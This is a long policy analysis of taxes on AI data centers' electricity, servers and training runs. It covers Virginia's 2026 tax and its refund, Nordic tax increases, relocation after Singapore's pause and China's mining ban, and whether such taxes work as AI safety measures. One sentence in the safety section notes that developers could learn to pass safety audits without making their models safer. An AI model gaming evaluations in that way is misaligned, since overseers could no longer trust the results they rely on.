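Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is almost constant and they wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. A gigawatt of computing would need about 3 square kilometers of solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need about 0.8 square kilometers of radiators at 60 degrees Celsius, because space has no air or water to carry heat away.

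Launch costs rule out moving data centers to space to avoid a tax for now. Suppose the chips, panels and radiators together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, with the servers possibly accounting for half. A one-gigawatt data center would then weigh 20,000 metric tons. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price of the cheapest large rockets in the mid-2020s, launching it would cost $30 billion. Spread over the life of the servers using Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, that is $7.2 billion a year, while the company would save only $590 million a year on electricity. A tax on electricity used on the ground would have to be about 93 cents per kilowatt-hour to make up the difference.

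If launches cost $200 per kilogram, a tax of about 5 cents would be enough. Both figures are rough because they leave out the cost of the panels and radiators, the difficulty of repairs and the saving on buildings. Moving to orbit also wouldn't necessarily let a company escape the tax. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, so Congress could tax the electricity generated by satellites registered in the United States.

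## Have data centers and cryptocurrency miners moved to escape taxes and bans?

Electricity taxes have not visibly driven data centers away, but bans have pushed both data centers and cryptocurrency miners across borders. In 2023 Sweden raised its tax on data centers' electricity by more than three times Virginia's rate, and companies have since announced billions of dollars of new sites in Sweden. Virginia's tax is only five months old. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, the world's mining capacity fell by half, then recovered in about six months. Taxes on servers seem to influence where data centers go more than taxes on power do, because servers cost much more.

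### What Virginia taxes

Virginia's tax came out of a budget dispute. The state began exempting data centers from sales tax on their equipment after the 2008 housing crash, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*, and in early 2026 the state Senate proposed ending the exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that this would amount to breaking a contract and could hurt the state's business climate, according to Aton's *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (2026). In June the two chambers agreed to keep the exemption, worth nearly $2 billion a year, and tax electricity instead.

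Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators owe 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour they use from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. The tax covers facilities that mainly store and process data and have at least 1 megawatt of power and cooling capacity. It applies to both utility power and power that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by installing gas turbines or solar panels.

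The law exempts facilities that mainly provide internet access or communication services. The law firm Greenberg Traurig infers from this exemption that AI is the main target (*Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, 2026). But the law also taxes ordinary cloud storage and corporate servers at the same rate as AI.

### The refund

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax and refunds any excess to operators in the next fiscal year, in proportion to what each paid. Operators together reach that limit when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.23 gigawatts, according to *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026), written for the Uptime Institute, a data center research firm.

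Above the limit, the refund turns a fixed rate into a fixed bill that the operators share. If one operator uses q kilowatt-hours and all operators together use Q, then, leaving aside the state's administrative costs, the operator ends up paying

net tax = $600 million × q / Q

The average tax per kilowatt-hour is $600 million divided by the industry's electricity use, so it falls as the industry grows. It is 1.1 cents at 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, 0.86 cents at 70 billion and 0.6 cents at 100 billion.

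Using less power still saves an operator money, but less than the official rate implies. Donnellan calculates that cutting a site's load by 1 megawatt all year lowers its tax bill by about $96,000 before any refund. If operators together use 70 billion kilowatt-hours, the saving after refunds is about $75,000 for a small operator. It is about $53,000 for a company that uses 30 percent of the total, because cutting its own use also shrinks the refund, and the company bears 30 percent of that loss.

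Because of the refund, a new data center can also lower the taxes that existing ones pay. Suppose existing sites use 60 billion kilowatt-hours and pay $600 million after refunds. A new 1-gigawatt site like the one in Epoch AI's cost model would use another 7.1 billion. It would pay $63 million, the existing sites would pay $63 million less, and the state would collect nothing extra. Greenberg Traurig takes the refund as a sign that legislators wanted to balance the budget rather than discourage data centers, since states don't usually cap what they collect from taxes on cigarettes and alcohol.

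### Why the first payments were so small

*New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that the state collected about $26 million for power used in July and August but had expected about $100 million. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of 1.6 gigawatts, while the forecast implied 6.1 gigawatts.

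Late payments are a more likely explanation than a drop in power use. The law gave regulators 60 days to issue guidelines and set the first collection for September, and utilities had to identify the customers who owed the tax and add a new line to their bills. Data centers almost certainly didn't cut their power use by three quarters in two months, since AI chips are worth running even under a much larger tax.

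Collections in October support this. The tax brought in $66.5 million that month and $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year, according to *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026). If the October payments covered a single month of power, data centers would have used more than 8 gigawatts on average, well above the forecast, so the payments probably included some money owed for the summer.

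The forecast may also have been too high. If the $91.4 million covers July through September, the average load was 3.8 gigawatts. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* puts data centers' share of Virginia's electricity at over 20 percent. The state uses roughly 140 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a fifth of that is an average load of 3.2 gigawatts. To reach the $600 million limit, data centers would have to use almost two fifths of the state's electricity.

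Virginia still projects that the tax will raise $600 million by June 30, 2027, which would require collecting almost $64 million a month from November on. If collections continue at October's pace, the total will be slightly above $620 million. If they match the average for July through September, it will be about $335 million, and nobody will get a refund. Neither outcome would show that the tax had changed the amount of computing that companies do, because the state didn't measure data centers' power use this way before the tax.

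### Have companies left Virginia?

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly blamed the tax for a decision to cancel or move a Virginia data center. The market research firm DC Byte expects the tax to have little effect on the state's appeal. But its *What New Taxes Mean for Virginia’s Data Center Market* also suggests that efficient, high-value work may stay while "more speculative projects like AI training" go elsewhere for better incentives, which is plausible but only a prediction.

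Even if some companies leave, others are waiting to take their place. The utility Dominion had requests to connect 70 gigawatts of data centers, and new requests faced a wait of more than 15 years, according to *Virginians’ Electric Bills Are on the Line* by the Piedmont Environmental Council, a local group that wants a pause in construction. As in Texas, many of these requests may be speculative, but even half of that capacity would be 35 gigawatts, more than five times the load at which refunds begin.

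The expiry date makes the tax a poor test of whether data centers will relocate. A typical US data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, so a site approved when the tax began would open just as the tax ended, and its owner would pay nothing unless the legislature renewed it. A company choosing a site in 2026 therefore has to guess what Virginia will charge after June 2028. The rate during the first two years matters mainly to sites that are already running or nearly finished.

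Many observers expect the tax to last. *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, a commentary on the blog Bacon's Rebellion, predicts that the state will not want to give up the revenue and may raise the rate. Donnellan advises operators to treat the tax as an early stage in the debate. A state study of the equipment exemption and other ways to raise revenue is due in December 2026, in time for the next legislative session.

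### A stake in more data centers

The revenue could make Virginia less willing to restrict data centers. In October, Virginia Democrats celebrated using it to help lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. In *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, an opinion column for Cardinal News, Yancey (2026) argues that spending the money this way could give the state a stake in seeing more data centers built. At the pace of the first four months of the fiscal year, $600 million would be about 2 percent of the state's general fund, which pays for schools, health care and other services.

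Yancey's argument is strongest while collections are below the limit, because each additional gigawatt then brings the state about $78 million a year. Once collections reach the limit, more data centers bring no more money from this tax, although they still pay local property taxes and other charges. Legislators could raise the limit when they decide whether to renew the tax.

Money that pays for a popular program is also hard to redirect. In December a Republican legislator announced a bill to give the proceeds to residential electricity customers instead, but Senate leaders thought it was unlikely to pass (Beyer, 2026, *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill to pass proceeds*).

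### The Nordic countries

Sweden, Norway and Finland provide a better test than Virginia because their tax increases were larger and have no expiry date. All three once taxed data centers' electricity at a very low industrial rate to attract investment, but have since moved them to the general rate. The table converts the increases to US cents and applies them to Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site.

| Country | Date | Old rate | General rate | Increase in US cents | Rise in total yearly cost |
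|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | July 2023 | 0.6 öre | 39.2 öre | 3.6 | 3.0% |
| Norway | 2023 | 0.5 øre | 15.8 øre | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| Finland | July 2026 | 0.05 euro cents | 2.24 euro cents | 2.5 | 2.1% |

The general rates change from year to year. Norway's was lower in the first three months of 2023, and Sweden's has since ranged from about 36 to 44 öre. The rate is about 10 öre lower in parts of northern Sweden, including Luleå, where Meta has a large data center.

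Sweden had introduced its discount in 2017, partly to compete with its neighbors. By 2023 the government considered it an expensive subsidy for an industry that created few jobs and needed power that other industries wanted. Headlines described the change as a tax increase of more than 6,000 percent, which is accurate but misleading, because the old rate was close to zero.

Large companies continued to announce investments in Sweden after the tax increase. In June 2024, less than a year after it took effect, Microsoft said it would spend 33.7 billion kronor (about $3.2 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure in the country over two years. A year later, the Canadian investment company Brookfield announced plans to invest up to 95 billion kronor in AI infrastructure, including a large data center in Strängnäs, west of Stockholm.

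Norway also raised its electricity tax on data centers, largely because, the government said, cryptocurrency miners were using scarce power and employing few people. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a 230-megawatt AI site near Narvik, in the far north, where wholesale power often costs only 2 or 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with an extra 1.5 cents of tax, power there is cheaper than in most of Europe or the United States, so a low pre-tax price can matter more than the tax.

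These announcements show that some AI companies will still invest in a country after electricity taxes rise by 1.5 to 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but others may have stayed away. The AI boom began at about the same time as the Swedish and Norwegian increases, and investment might have grown faster without them. Companies also often build less than they announce. Finland's increase is too recent to have affected much construction, but its effect is easier to separate from the boom's because companies were already planning large AI sites there when it began.

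Bitcoin miners had much more reason to leave. Norway's increase would take nearly all of the 1.57-cent margin of the miner in the earlier example, and Sweden's would make that miner lose about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Taxes on servers

State sales tax exemptions for servers are worth much more to data centers than Virginia's electricity tax costs them. Virginia's operators saved $1.94 billion in the 2025 fiscal year on $33.2 billion of equipment and software, or almost 6 percent of the purchase price. Donnellan cautions that operators reported these figures themselves and that the total savings change with the pace of construction. Even so, the savings are more than three times the most the state can keep from the electricity tax.

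Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the state's data center tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. This is very high for a tax incentive. Typical ones change between 2 and 25 percent of companies' location decisions, according to a research review by the economist Timothy Bartik. The auditors had reasons to expect a stronger effect for data centers, which buy and replace a lot of expensive equipment, can serve customers from many places and could get similar exemptions in other states.

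The 90 percent refers to investment that would still have been made, but outside Virginia. If the auditors are right, taxing servers in one state mainly moves data centers to another. The leakage rate would then be close to 100 percent, meaning that nearly all the AI compute lost in the taxing state would be built elsewhere.

A rough calculation extends the auditors' estimate to the electricity tax. For a 1-gigawatt site, losing the usual state tax breaks costs as much as an electricity tax of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If companies' decisions changed in proportion to the cost, Virginia's 1.1-cent tax would divert about 17 percent of investment. That is probably too high for 2026. The auditors made their estimate when grid connections were easier to get, and a company that has waited years for one in Virginia will not readily give it up.

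Taxes can lead a company to move work when it has spare capacity elsewhere, as Microsoft did in Washington State. Microsoft had built a data center in Quincy, where hydroelectric power cost 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state then decided that data centers didn't qualify for a sales tax exemption meant for manufacturers. In August 2009 Microsoft announced that it would move its new Azure cloud service to other data centers because of "a change in local tax laws". It invited customers to use its site in San Antonio, Texas, where power was more expensive.

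In 2010 Washington's legislature exempted data centers from the tax, and construction in Quincy resumed. The tax's effect is unusually clear in this case because Microsoft had also named it as the reason for moving Azure. But Azure had not yet launched commercially, so the move disrupted few customers and required few servers. A company training a frontier model today would have to find hundreds of thousands of idle chips in another state. Microsoft moved only the computing work and kept using the building for other services.

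By the summer of 2026, Maine had repealed its tax exemption for data centers, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona had suspended theirs, according to Greenberg Traurig. Texas legislators are reconsidering theirs too. When Texas created its exemption thirteen years ago, legislators expected it to cost at most $14 million in the following two-year budget, but the state now projects a cost of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*.

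*Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that losing an exemption could raise the cost of new projects by 7 percent or more. At Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site, an electricity tax would have to be about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour to add as much. These repeals give companies a stronger reason to move than Virginia's tax does, and some may make Virginia more attractive. For example, a company that left Virginia for Ohio would save 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour but might have to pay sales tax on its servers.

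As more states end their exemptions, companies have fewer places to go, so the repeals would increasingly reduce total compute instead of moving it.

### Singapore's pause

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used too much of its land and power. Data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept rationing capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants, less than a tenth of what a large AI site now uses.

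Much of the growth went to nearby Johor, in Malaysia, where land and power are cheaper and a company can serve customers in Singapore with almost no extra delay. According to one industry count, Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had several hundred megawatts in operation, and more than 1 gigawatt including sites planned or under construction.

Data centers move slowly, even when companies can't build where they want. Johor still had almost no capacity in 2021, the third year of Singapore's pause, so a study that ended then would have found almost no leakage there. Companies first had to find sites, arrange power and build, and Singapore was still finishing projects it had already approved.

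By 2024, however, Johor's growth was too large for the pause alone to explain. Chinese companies wanted computing outside China, partly because of US export controls, and demand for AI was growing everywhere. Singapore could hardly have hosted gigawatts of new data centers under any policy. The pause probably sent the first projects to Johor, and the power lines, fiber connections and contractors they brought made it easier for others to follow.

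### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and within weeks several provinces ordered miners to shut down. Miners run specialized chips that guess solutions to a numerical puzzle, and the network rewards whoever finds one first. The number of guesses per second worldwide, a measure of mining capacity, fell from about 180 quintillion in mid-May to fewer than 90 quintillion in early July.

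The world's mining capacity was back to its earlier peak by December 2021. University of Cambridge researchers, who estimate miners' locations from data that groups of miners share, found that China's share of capacity fell from 46 percent in April to nearly zero in July. The US share rose from 17 to 35 percent between April and August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent. Companies shipped machines abroad, and manufacturers sent new ones to other countries.

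Some of the miners who seemed to leave China came back or may never have left. China's share of mining rose again to about 20 percent in September, probably because miners there stopped hiding their locations. A small mining operation can run in a warehouse or next to a remote hydroelectric dam without attracting much attention, but a 1-gigawatt AI data center can't.

Bitcoin miners also earn more coins when others leave. The network pays out a nearly fixed number of coins each day, however many machines are running, and makes the mining puzzle easier when machines shut down. After the ban, it cut the difficulty by 28 percent in a single step, the largest cut in its history. With half the machines gone, each remaining machine earned about twice as many coins. Bitcoin's price also reached a record that November, which encouraged miners to plug in any machine they could find power for.

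Without the ban, mining capacity would probably have kept growing through 2021, so returning to the May level in December left the network at least half a year behind. Even though the ban covered nearly half of the world's mining capacity, it delayed growth by months rather than years.

Kazakhstan, a new host for miners, then ran short of power. In January 2022 it began taxing miners 1 tenge (about 0.2 cents) per kilowatt-hour, and later that month the national grid operator cut off their power. The country's share of mining had already fallen to about 13 percent, and it fell further after the cutoff. The government later raised the tax to as much as 25 tenge for miners with the cheapest power. Because the shortage and the taxes came together, we can't tell how much of the decline the taxes caused, but a tax of 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour probably mattered less than losing power.

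### Why AI companies would move less readily

Few computing industries could respond to the price of power more strongly or quickly than cryptocurrency miners. Electricity makes up around 80 percent of a typical miner's running expenses, not counting the cost of the machines. Miners sell the same product at a world price, so they can't pass a tax on to customers. They also have few customers to keep, little data to move and no need for a fast network.

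Cryptocurrency miners' machines are cheap for the power they use, so miners lose less money when the machines sit idle during a move. In 2021 a new mining machine cost roughly $10,000 and drew about 3.25 kilowatts, or about $3,000 per kilowatt. Foxconn's figures for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers work out to about $32,000 per kilowatt. If both owners count 24% of the purchase price as a yearly cost, using Epoch AI's factor, a month of idleness costs the miner about $60 per kilowatt and the AI company about $640.

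Virginia's tax comes to $96 a year for each kilowatt of constant use. If a miner moves to avoid the tax and its machines are idle for a month, the tax savings make up for the loss in less than eight months. An AI company would need more than six years, longer than it is likely to keep the servers.

A ban changes this comparison, because the machines earn nothing if they stay. An AI company would then have more reason than a miner to move its servers, since they are worth about ten times as much per kilowatt. But the move would be harder, because AI servers need liquid cooling, fast networks and hundreds of megawatts in one place or in several closely linked ones, while many miners needed only a shed, fans and a power line. The share of AI computing that eventually moved could be as high as it was for mining, but the move would probably take years instead of months.

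## Could an electricity tax work as a safety measure?

An electricity tax could easily pay for AI oversight, but it is a weak tool for slowing frontier training. At the rates legislatures have considered, it would delay developers by days or weeks, and most of the tax would fall on computing that poses little danger. Taxes on large training runs, limits on compute and safety rules for developers would target the danger more directly, but they are harder to enforce because a government would need to know what developers do with their chips as well as how much power they use.

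### The case for the tax

Utilities already meter electricity for billing, so a government can tax it without defining what counts as AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares an electricity tax with taxes on tokens and on purchases of computing time. A token tax largely misses training, because a developer doesn't buy tokens to build its own model. Companies can avoid a tax on purchases of computing time by running their own data centers. An electricity tax covers training, inference and company-owned sites. Virginia began charging one within weeks of agreeing on it, although the first payments came in late. The tax also falls mainly on the largest users, since a 1-gigawatt site pays about 500 times as much as a bank's 2-megawatt server hall.

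Faivre and Cen add that the US Senate can pass a tax by simple majority, through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. A safety program attached to the tax might not pass this way, because senators can strike provisions that affect the budget only incidentally.

The revenue could make a large difference to oversight, which costs little by industry standards. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 fiscal year. Up to $10 million of it was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. The institute asked for $73 million for 2027, which the tax on a single 1-gigawatt site at Virginia's rate would cover. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, an Effective Altruism Forum post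 that argues for taxing AI to fund safety work, assumes a salary of $400,000 per researcher. At that salary, the $1.76 billion a year expected from the Salinas bill would pay 4,400 researchers. Fees on tobacco manufacturers, which help pay for federal regulation of their products, are a precedent.

But neither Virginia's law nor the Salinas bill sets aside any money for AI oversight, and Congress could find $73 million without a new tax. Faivre and Cen reply that yearly budgets depend on shifting political priorities, and that a dedicated tax would give regulators a steadier income. That is a good argument for a very small tax, since raising $73 million from the 176 billion kilowatt-hours that data centers used in 2023 would take 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a twenty-fourth of the Salinas rate.

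### Harmless and dangerous computing

The tax is the same per kilowatt-hour whether the electricity is used to process bank records or train a frontier model, although the bank should pay nothing for the danger of frontier training. To set a rate that reflects that danger, a government would have to estimate it in dollars. Suppose a training run as large as Grok 4's had a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm would be $10 million, or about 3 cents for each of the run's 310 million kilowatt-hours. If the chance were one in 10,000, the rate would be more than $3. Faivre and Cen consider such probabilities inherently speculative.

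The danger also varies between training runs of the same size. Lester, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point against *Data Taxation*, a proposal to slow the most advanced AI by taxing training data. A uniform carbon tax suits motorists because a thousand of them do about a thousand times as much climate damage as one. But the first company to train a model of a new level of ability adds most of the risk, and those that catch up later add less. An electricity tax would charge them all the same for the same amount of power. Lester may underestimate the risk from the later companies, though. Each extra company with a dangerous model could misuse it or have it stolen, and close rivals push the leader to hurry.

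Congress could exempt smaller sites, for example by raising the threshold in the Salinas bill from 1 megawatt to 100. That would spare most banks and hospitals. It would still tax video, cloud storage and ordinary AI services at large sites, and it would give companies a reason to build 99-megawatt sites and link them with fiber.

An electricity tax has the advantage of adding about the same percentage to the cost of training and inference, so it gives developers little reason to switch from one to the other. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered a different proposal, a small fixed tax on each request to a language model, meant to discourage people from leaving AI systems running unsupervised. He argued that it would push developers toward training more powerful models, so that each request was worth more. Inference can also cause harm, since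 people who use a model for cyberattacks or fraud do so by running it.

### Would more expensive computing make AI safer?

Even if a tax slowed AI slightly, it might not make it safer, because developers use compute for safety research too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this choice. Competing developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning the race, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. For each developer,

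p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xp and Xs are the compute spent on each. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a developer cuts both kinds of compute to a fraction c, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). Less compute therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the same condition when they let identical developers choose their own split between safety and performance.

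Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, so its odds of avoiding one are 9 to 1. A worldwide tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cut compute by 15 percent at an elasticity of 2. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 9.8 to 1 and the chance of disaster falls to 9.3 percent. If θ is 0.5, the chance of disaster rises to 10.4 percent. Virginia's rate would change that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point in either direction.

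Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models. People who expect more capable systems to be much harder to control should expect a high value, and for them the model supports making compute more expensive everywhere. Jensen and colleagues find that closely matched developers are more likely to cut corners on safety, at least when safety gets much harder as performance rises. A tax only in the United States could therefore increase the danger if it narrowed the lead of American developers, even though the same tax worldwide would reduce it. The model has no time dimension, so it leaves out what governments and researchers could do with a delay.

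A tax could reward safety more directly. In a summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that simply changing prices doesn't look especially promising and that a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better. Faivre and Cen suggest similar exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks. Refunding half of a tax of 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour would save a 1-gigawatt site $113 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing. But the site's operator pays the tax, and the developer being audited is often a tenant, so the law would have to make sure the tenant got the refund. Developers could also learn to pass the audit without making their models much safer.

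### Would training move to places with weaker oversight?

Opponents of AI taxes often warn that the taxes would drive development abroad. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation, argues that a US compute tax would redirect investment without slowing AI worldwide. It mentions Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centers. ITIF is mainly concerned with American leadership, but its argument should also worry safety advocates. If frontier training moved to a country that doesn't require developers to run tests or report incidents, the same amount of AI development would continue with less oversight.

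A tax of 1 cent is unlikely to cause this, because even a short delay in opening a foreign site would cancel the saving. Most companies that moved to avoid a state tax would go to another American state, where the same federal law applies. Oversight abroad also isn't always weaker. Finland, one of the more attractive alternatives, applies the European Union's AI Act, which places more duties on developers than US federal law does.

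The objection that training would move abroad is stronger for a tax of 10 cents, which would be enough to make several countries more profitable locations than the United States. A low rate would send little training abroad but also do little to slow frontier AI, and raising it would increase both effects, so a legislature can't easily avoid both main objections at once. To do so, it would have to tax the computing wherever it took place.

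### Senator Wyden's proposal

Senator Wyden's plan of August 2026 includes a rule of this kind, but only for data centers in space. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would charge operators a low single-digit percentage of their US data centers' receipts. At 3 percent, a 1-gigawatt site with $10 billion in annual receipts would owe $300 million a year, the same as under an electricity tax of about 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The proposal would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators and small corporate IT departments. For all but the largest companies, it would also exempt the share of a site's equipment that dates from before 2024.

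A company that trains models in its own data center doesn't bill itself for that work, so it has no receipts from it. The staff would therefore calculate minimum receipts from part of the cost of the equipment and buildings, yearly expenses such as wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The company would pay tax on that minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was greater. The rule would cover operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data center assets, as well as sites that do most of their work for one customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. It would probably cover most frontier training.

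The tax would apply to an orbital data center that serves American customers. If its owner claims that it is a foreign asset, those customers would have to withhold tax from their payments and send it to the government. At a 3 percent withholding rate, a developer that owed an orbital operator $100 million would pay the operator $97 million and the Treasury $3 million.

The withholding tax doesn't cover foreign data centers on the ground. The staff say these merit further consideration, and that non-tax obstacles and America's lead in data centers may already keep companies from leaving. Lautz and colleagues criticize this gap, which they think could push investment overseas. If the tax rate is low, the evidence on delays and chip export rules mostly supports the staff's view that companies may stay.

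Congress could extend the withholding tax to ground sites abroad. A developer that rented $1 billion of computing in Canada would then withhold $30 million at a 3 percent rate. If it owned the Canadian site, it would make no rental payment to withhold from, so Congress would need something like the staff's calculated minimum for American companies' data centers worldwide. Other governments might retaliate, as the United States has threatened to do with tariffs over foreign taxes on American digital services.

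### Border charges for steel and for AI models

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full legal effect in January 2026, charges importers for the pollution from producing steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity abroad. Importers report the emissions from making each product and buy certificates at about the price of a European carbon permit. They can deduct any carbon price the producer paid at home. Suppose making a ton of steel releases 2 tons of carbon dioxide, the European price is €80 per ton and the producer has already paid €10 per ton. The importer owes 2 × €70, or €140. The EU is phasing in the charge through 2034 as it withdraws free permits from its own factories.

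A similar charge on AI would equal the electricity used to train a model multiplied by the tax rate in the country where the model is sold. If xAI had trained Grok 4 abroad, the charge for selling it in a country with Virginia's rate would be $3.4 million. Almost every step before this calculation would be harder for AI than for steel.

An import charge would be harder to collect on an AI model than on steel, which has to pass through a port where an official can weigh it. A model may never enter the country, because users can send questions to a server abroad and get back only text. If a model file does cross the border, it looks like any other data. When the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do, there may be no seller or importer to charge.

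Unlike a ton of steel, which goes to one buyer, a model can also be sold in many countries at once. If twenty countries each charged for all the electricity used in training, the developer would pay for the same electricity twenty times. If each country charged only in proportion to its share of sales, the countries would have to agree on how to measure sales, and a developer could still train abroad and pay nothing on the share sold in countries with no charge.

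A government would also have to decide which electricity to count. Including experiments and abandoned models as well as the final training run could at least quadruple the charge on Grok 4. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs uses little electricity, though training the stronger model may have used a great deal. The EU lets steel importers use standard values when they don't have data from the mill. A government could do the same for AI and set the values high to give developers a reason to open their records.

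The charge would be easier to enforce because there are only a few frontier developers and most of them want American and European customers. A government can make access to its market depend on disclosure, and it can fine a company that has offices and bank accounts in the country. The charge would therefore work better on large companies that sell their models than on companies that give them away.

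### Taxes and limits when demand is uncertain

A government that wants companies to use less compute can raise the price of compute or limit its quantity. If the government knew exactly how companies would respond, the two would have the same effect. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the government doesn't know. A tax on pollution, for example, sets the most that companies will pay to avoid a unit of pollution but leaves the total amount uncertain, while a cap sets the amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

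Weitzman's formula compares the expected results. Applied to reductions in compute, it is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

where Δ is the advantage of a tax over a cap. C″ is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit of compute rises, and B″ is how fast the safety benefit of doing so changes. B″ is usually negative, because the first reductions do the most good. σ measures how far companies' costs typically turn out from what the government expected.

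Suppose each further unit given up costs companies $4 million more than the one before, and their costs typically turn out $8 million per unit higher or lower than expected. If each further unit adds $1 million less safety benefit than the one before, the tax does better than the cap by $6 million. If it adds $10 million less, the cap does better by $12 million. Which measure is better depends on whether the cost of each further unit rises faster than its safety benefit falls, and greater uncertainty about costs widens the difference between the two measures.

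Demand for compute is very uncertain. If a government expects compute to double in a year and it grows 2.6-fold instead, a fixed tax leaves compute 30 percent above the target after one year and 69 percent above after two. With an elasticity of 2 and enough chips for sale, the tax would have to rise by 17 cents per kilowatt-hour to correct the first year's error. A cap would hold compute at the target, but companies would bid up the price of permits to about $1.2 billion a year for a 1-gigawatt site.

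The government also doesn't know how strongly companies respond to cost. To cut compute by 10 percent, it would need a worldwide tax of 6.5 cents if the elasticity is 2, but 28 cents if it is 0.5.

A tax is usually better than a cap for limiting climate damage, because the damage grows gradually with emissions and an unexpected extra gigawatt does only slightly more harm than the one before. A cap makes more sense if AI becomes dangerous above some level of compute, because going a little over could be disastrous. But nobody knows where that level is, and if it could lie anywhere in a wide range, each additional unit of compute carries a similar risk of crossing it, which reduces the advantage of a cap. The possibility of sudden jumps in model capability still favors a cap, because companies are likely to want much more compute than expected just when the danger may be rising.

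*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the comparison to several governments that affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government should still apply the original formula to its own costs and benefits. These uncertainties are probably not independent for AI, because a breakthrough would raise demand for compute in every country at once.

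### Taxes on chips and training runs

A tax on AI chips could raise the cost of computing much more than a typical electricity tax. At Foxconn's 1-gigawatt site, a 10 percent tax on $32 billion of servers would be $3.2 billion. Spread over the servers' life using Epoch AI's factor, that is $768 million a year, about what an electricity tax of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost at Epoch AI's site. Only a few companies design these chips, so few taxpayers would need checking, and Mowshowitz notes that the tax would also create a system for tracking the hardware.

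Even a large chip tax would only delay growth. If every country taxed servers at 100 percent, the yearly cost of Foxconn's site would rise by about 70 percent. With a price elasticity of demand for compute between 1.1 and 2, compute would reach any given level 10 to 18 months later. The delay would be shorter while chips are scarce. A national tax would not cover chips that American companies install abroad unless it applied to worldwide sales by chip designers such as Nvidia.

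Economists mostly dislike this kind of tax, though often for reasons that don't settle whether it would improve safety. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advise against taxing compute until AI systems produce most of the economy's output, because taxing it earlier would discourage investment. They say they do not consider existential risk as a reason for taxation. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that such a tax may make sense for people who want less AI.

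Mowshowitz prefers to tax large training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size. Suppose the tax on a run of 10^26 operations were $100 million and grew with the square of the compute. The tax would be $10 billion on a run ten times as large and $25 million on one half the size. There would be little or no tax on smaller models and ordinary use. He argues that this tax would be much easier to enforce than a tax on use, because there are fewer and larger targets and officials who find a powerful model in use can ask whether anyone paid the tax on it.

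But a steeply rising rate gives developers a strong reason to split their work. A developer would owe $50 million for two half-size runs instead of $100 million for one full-size run, so the law would need rules for when separate stages count as one run. Experiments, which use most of the research compute, might each be too small to incur much tax. A developer could also avoid some of the tax by training on the outputs of a stronger model.

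### A moratorium on data centers

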